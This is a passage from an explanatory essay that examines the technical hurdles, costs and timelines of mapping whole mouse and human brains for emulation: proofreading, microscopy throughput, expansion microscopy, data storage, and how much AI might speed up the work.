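Getting the barcodes into the cells is harder. Nearly every neuron has to receive the genes, because the software must trace any neuron without them by shape alone. The neurons also need varied combinations of proteins. If each of 18 proteins appeared in only a fifth of neurons instead of half, two random neurons would match about once in 1,000 times, compared with once in 262,144. Only living cells can make the proteins, so barcoding a human brain would mean delivering genes to billions of neurons before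 the person died. This rules out the brains people now donate after death.

Schons writes in the guide that with barcodes "no tracing or proofreading is required", but Payne, who is trying to build the method, expects the software to miss some errors and wants better tools for the people who will have to fix them. In December 2024, he planned to increase both the number of barcodes and the volume of tissue about tenfold each year, and to reach a whole mouse brain within five years.

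### Is proofreading nearly solved?

Schons reports that many experts believe the field is on track toward "solving" proofreading soon. That is easy to believe for flies, because Huang and colleagues found that their software could have achieved 90% of the benefit of one proofreading task on the male fly with 20% of the effort. Zanichelli and colleagues make a narrower claim about mammals. They think the latest software has made it affordable to reconstruct a cubic millimetre completely, but they still list proofreading as an important bottleneck.

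In April 2026, PATHFINDER's lead developer, Januszewski, sounded less confident than Schons, who had consulted him. Januszewski and Rieger (2026) wrote in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* that reconstructing entire mammalian brains "remains far out of reach" and that checking by human experts is still the most time-consuming step. By mid-2026, most of MICrONS had still not been proofread.

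Schons could still be right about the direction. An error rate that falls tenfold in one step might do so again, and two or three more such steps would leave people little to proofread in a mouse brain. But nobody has shown this on a large piece of mammalian brain. Januszewski and Rieger say Google has started mapping a small section of mouse brain, which should provide a test. Proofreading a cubic millimetre would take seven or eight person-years at Schons's rate, but more than 60 at 2.4 minutes per error.

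## What would it take to map a whole mouse brain, and then a human one?

Even if software took over all the proofreading, laboratories would still have to cut up a whole brain and image it. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, roughly 500 times that of MICrONS. With voxels 10 nanometres wide, it contains 5 × 10¹⁷ of them. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate how long twenty 91-beam electron microscopes would need if each ran day and night at an effective 200 million voxels a second:

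5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (20 × 2 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

This comes to about 80 machine-years, which is a best case because it assumes 200 million, the top of their range. At 100 million, the bottom of the range, the same job would take forty microscopes.

In another chapter they estimate 40 to 50 microscopes for five years, without explaining the difference. Each microscope would image only 63 to 79 million voxels a second, which is below the range they give. They may have scaled up from a five-year project to image 10 cubic millimetres, since a mouse brain is about 50 times larger. But that project has two microscopes, which could image that volume in under two years even at 100 million voxels a second.

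Schons reports that Wellcome's 2023 estimate was 20 microscopes for about five years, at a cost of $200 to 300 million. That implies about 160 million voxels a second, comfortably within the range. The price also looks reasonable. An advanced instrument costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and three to five years of maintenance costs about as much again, so twenty bought at $5 million each would come to $200 million with maintenance. But the price depends on keeping the microscopes busy. Zanichelli and colleagues put the running cost of such instruments at $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, and at those rates 80 machine-years would cost $0.7 to 3.5 billion.

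A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres has about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels. One microscope imaging 200 million voxels a second would take about 190,000 years to scan it. Finishing in a decade would take 19,000 microscopes at that rate, and Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 at current speeds. They compare the necessary facility to a semiconductor plant.

### Swelling the tissue

Expansion microscopy (ExM) enlarges tissue so that a light microscope can resolve finer detail. Researchers fix the brain, cut it into sections typically 50 to 70 micrometres thick, and form a water-absorbing gel throughout each section. They denature the proteins to loosen the tissue, then add water, which makes the gel swell and pull the tissue's molecules apart. For greater expansion, they embed the swollen sample in a second gel that holds its shape, then in a third that swells again. General protein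 dyes show the outlines of cells, and antibodies mark particular proteins. M'Saad and colleagues (2022) expanded mouse brain tissue about 24-fold this way in four to five days and could see features about 15 nanometres across with a standard microscope.

The effective resolution is the microscope's own resolution divided by the expansion factor. A light microscope that resolves 250 nanometres can in principle resolve about 16 nanometres in tissue expanded 16-fold. LICONN, a method Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025, reached about 20 nanometres across the image and 50 in depth, which was enough to trace all the neurons in small blocks of mouse cortex and hippocampus. The researchers used the same kind of segmentation as for EM and report similar accuracy after proofreading.

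LICONN images also contain molecular information. Antibodies marked proteins on the sending and receiving sides of synapses, which distinguished excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones. Another antibody showed gap junctions between astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal cell. Gap junctions between neurons would need different markers. Tavakoli and colleagues trained software to predict the locations of some synaptic proteins from the structural image alone, which could reduce the rounds of staining needed.

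LICONN's weakness is its speed. It took 6.5 hours to image 0.001 cubic millimetres, recording about 17 million voxels a second. ExA-SPIM, a light-sheet microscope that Glaser and colleagues described in 2024, records 946 million voxels a second and can image a whole mouse brain, expanded threefold, in 24 hours per colour channel. But its resolution after fourfold expansion is 250 nanometres across and 750 in depth, which is far too coarse to resolve synapses.

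None of the systems that Zanichelli and colleagues describe combines that speed with that resolution. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo by the LessWrong user djbinder that builds largely on the joint review, estimates what a system with both would achieve. The table adds the equivalent figures for a mouse.

| System | Resolution in original tissue | Voxels per second | Machine-years, mouse | Machine-years, human |
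|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91-beam EM | 10 nm voxels | 100–200 million | 80–160 | 190,000–380,000 |
| LICONN | 20 nm across, 50 nm deep | 17 million | 370 | 900,000 |
| ExA-SPIM | 250 nm across, 750 nm deep | 946 million | one day per channel, but no synapses | not applicable |
| LICONN tissue at ExA-SPIM speed (hypothetical) | 20 nm across, 50 nm deep | 946 million | 7 | 16,000 |

LICONN already does better here than its voxel rate suggests. It is 12 times slower than the best effective EM rate, but its voxels are larger, so it needs only about five times as many machine-years. Its microscope costs a few hundred thousand dollars rather than millions. The comparison somewhat overstates LICONN's performance, because only the EM rates allow for downtime.

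The last row is much less certain. Glaser's group is developing a lens that should reach 50 to 150 nanometres with more expansion, but that is still several times too coarse. Expanding tissue 16-fold in each direction also spreads the same molecules through about 4,000 times the volume, so each voxel may give off less light and need a longer exposure. A mouse brain expanded that much would fill about two litres. In his guide, Schons calculates that a human brain expanded 24-fold would take up 18 cubic metres and weigh about 19 tonnes. Nobody has attempted ExM near that scale, and uneven swelling still distorts images of large samples.

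X-rays could avoid much of the cutting because they penetrate millimetres of tissue. Bosch and colleagues (2023) used them to resolve individual synapses at better than 40 nanometres, but only in samples tens of micrometres across. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of about ten synchrotrons (large accelerators that produce intense X-rays), is much faster, imaging a cubic millimetre a minute, and aims to cover a whole human brain. But its voxels are 300 nanometres wide, so it will map cells and long-range fibres rather than synapses.

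### Storing the images

At two bytes per voxel, the images of a mouse brain take up about 1 exabyte, or a million terabytes. Schons reports Wellcome's figure as 500 petabytes, which is what one byte per voxel would give. A human brain would need 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, over 2,000 times as much as a mouse's. In 2024, Payne estimated that storing one mouse brain's raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion.

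Li and colleagues (2024) compressed EM images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to reconstruct. At that ratio, a mouse brain would need about 8 petabytes of storage. At the cloud price djbinder uses, $20 per terabyte per month, this would cost about $2 million a year instead of $240 million. A human brain would still need 16 to 22 exabytes, which would cost roughly $4 to 5 billion a year in the cloud, though djbinder expects a project's own hardware to be far cheaper.

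Moving the data is also feasible if the compression happens at the microscope. Imaging a human brain in a year would produce about 600 terabits a second in greyscale, or 5 after compression. With thirty colours, the compressed rate would be 140 terabits a second, assuming colour images compress as well as greyscale EM. That is well below the 13 petabits a second that Google has demonstrated inside a data centre. But compressing too hard could lose important details, and nobody yet knows which ones an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want early whole-brain projects to keep enough raw data to show structures inside cells, such as the vesicles that hold neurotransmitter. Li's team tested whether compression preserved the neurons, which is a less demanding standard.

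### The 10-cubic-millimetre projects

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched BRAIN CONNECTS in 2023, with $150 million for 11 projects over five years. According to Schons, the programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

One group, led by Harvard and including Google, planned to reconstruct and proofread 10 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus for $33 million. Google expected about 25 petabytes of data. Another group, led by the Allen Institute, received about $6.1 million in its first year to image up to 10 cubic millimetres along a loop that links the cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus. It also plans to match the neurons it maps to cell types known from gene expression. Together the two blocks would make up about 4% of a mouse brain.

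The Harvard project ran into trouble in early 2025, when NIH's funding priorities changed. That autumn, Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that the project's technical work seemed to be continuing without NIH support. Google's mouse mapping was under way by April 2026.

### Schons's prices and dates

Schons gives separate figures for maps and for emulations, and it is easy to confuse them.

| Goal | Cost | Date |
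|---|---|---|
| First mouse map | $100 million (start of the essay), low hundreds of millions (later in the essay), $200–300 million (guide) | about five years' work |
| Later mouse maps | tens of millions (essay), $50–75 million (guide) | none given |
| First human map | about $100 billion | none given |
| Later human maps | tens of billions | none given |
| First mouse emulation | about $1 billion | 2030s |
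| First human emulation | tens of billions | late 2040s |

The $100 million figure is the hardest to defend. According to the guide, MICrONS cost about that much for a single cubic millimetre, including the activity recordings, and Wellcome's estimate for imaging alone is two to three times higher. Schons bases the $100 million figure on ExM, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER. But LICONN's cortex sample was 0.001 cubic millimetres and the PRISM pilot's about 0.01, so those methods would have to scale up 500,000-fold and 50,000-fold to cover a mouse brain. His higher estimates are more plausible, and they fit better with Zanichelli and colleagues, who list a first mouse connectome among projects costing $100 million or more.

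The guide also suggests that the average price per brain could fall below $50 million if one facility mapped several mice. It assumes $150 million to $250 million for equipment and $30 million to $90 million for each brain. Even at the lowest of those figures, the facility would have to map eight brains to bring the average below $50 million. If each brain cost $50 million or more, the average would always stay above that amount.

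For a human brain, Schons multiplies the mouse figures by about 1,000. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, but imaging and storage depend on volume, which is 2,400 times greater. Scaling the guide's price for later mouse maps by volume gives $120 to 180 billion, so the $100 billion estimate is the right order of magnitude but probably low. Even $100 billion is more than $1 per neuron. Schons bases his target of $10 per mouse neuron on a budget of about $1 billion, which would allow $0.01 per neuron for a human brain. That budget could cover the first mouse map, but a human map would cost about 100 times as much.

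Wellcome's schedule was much longer than Schons's five years. The essay cites up to 17 years for a mouse brain, while Wellcome's own summary recommends a goal of 10 to 15 years, or 2033 to 2038 if counted from 2023.

The emulation forecasts are even less certain. They assume that someone first builds a convincing model of a brain with under a million neurons, which Schons expects to take three to eight years. He says costs could easily be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for humans. The forecasts are also for a generic brain, assembled from many animals or people, rather than a copy of one individual. A human emulation at tens of billions of dollars would cost less than the first human map at today's prices, so the forecast only works if mapping gets several times cheaper by the 2040s.

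### How much could AI speed this up?

Schons doubts that AI will shorten these timelines much. He calls brain emulation "fundamentally not a digital process", with dozens of sequential steps, many of them limited by chemistry. It also requires expensive equipment and skills that take years to learn in the lab.

For the map alone, though, much of the work is computation, or labour that software can replace. In the version of Wellcome's estimates that Payne charted, imaging takes five years, aligning and segmenting the images two, and proofreading 7 to 15. In sequence, those stages would take 14 to 22 years, so the 17-year schedule must allow for some overlap. If software cut the time needed after imaging to almost nothing, the map would take about five years, making it roughly three to four times faster. Software has already improved enough that, according to Schons, processing a mouse brain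 on 1,000 graphics processors would take one to two years in 2025, down from 226 years in 2022.

More microscopes could shorten the remaining five years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that chemical preparation would take at least several weeks, and that the rest of the time depends on how much equipment runs in parallel. djbinder estimates that the hypothetical fast ExM system would process a human brain in a year with about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory staff. The microscopes would cost about $4 billion, compared with Schons's $100 billion for the whole map. The calculations are in the memo's appendix, which djbinder produced with the AI model Claude.

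That estimate probably understates the difficulty of the chemistry. It assumes blocks 1 millimetre thick and four hours for each round of staining, whereas expansion protocols typically use sections of 50 to 70 micrometres. The time a stain takes to soak in rises roughly with the square of the thickness, so a 1-millimetre block would need nearly 300 times as long as a 60-micrometre section. Cutting the brain into 60-micrometre sections would avoid the wait but create about 17 times as many pieces to handle and rejoin.

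Testing is slow too. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that later finds it missed an important protein can't scan the same brain again. It would have to practise on mice first, and djbinder considers two months per attempt optimistic. AI could choose better experiments and design robots to run them, but each experiment would still take weeks.

These limits add up to months or a few years, far short of the decades Schons forecasts. Much of the remaining time goes to raising money, inventing methods and learning how neurons behave, and AI could help with at least the last two. djbinder largely agrees with Schons about the present pace, but estimates that human emulation could follow within several years of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially any intellectual work). So Schons's argument gives good reason to expect a minimum duration, but weaker reason to think human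 emulation won't arrive until the late 2040s.

### What a finished map would leave out

An EM map of a mouse brain would lack most molecular detail, including the receptors and ion channels that affect how each neuron responds. Antibodies can label one or two proteins per section in EM. ExM can show four to six per round and about 20 over several rounds, but each round adds imaging time. Schons says a good model might need hundreds of molecular labels. At five per round, labeling 100 proteins would require imaging the whole brain 20 times. Many signals also travel outside synapses. Researchers have found between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain, many of which carry messages between cells, and a wiring map doesn't record where they go.

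As with the worm, one map would describe only one animal, and nobody has measured how much the wiring of a whole brain differs between mice. Measuring this would take several maps, so the cost of mapping the second and third mouse matters as much as the cost of mapping the first. Mapping more than one person would matter at least as much, but at tens of billions of dollars each, it is hard to imagine anyone paying for it.

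Finally, a map shows a brain at only one moment. Synapses can change within minutes, and axons and dendrites grow or retract over days and weeks. Both EM and ExM need dead tissue, so researchers can't map the same brain before and after it learns something. They can compare trained animals with untrained ones, but then they have to separate the effects of learning from ordinary differences between individuals. Without the rules for how synapses change, a model built from the map might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form a new memory.
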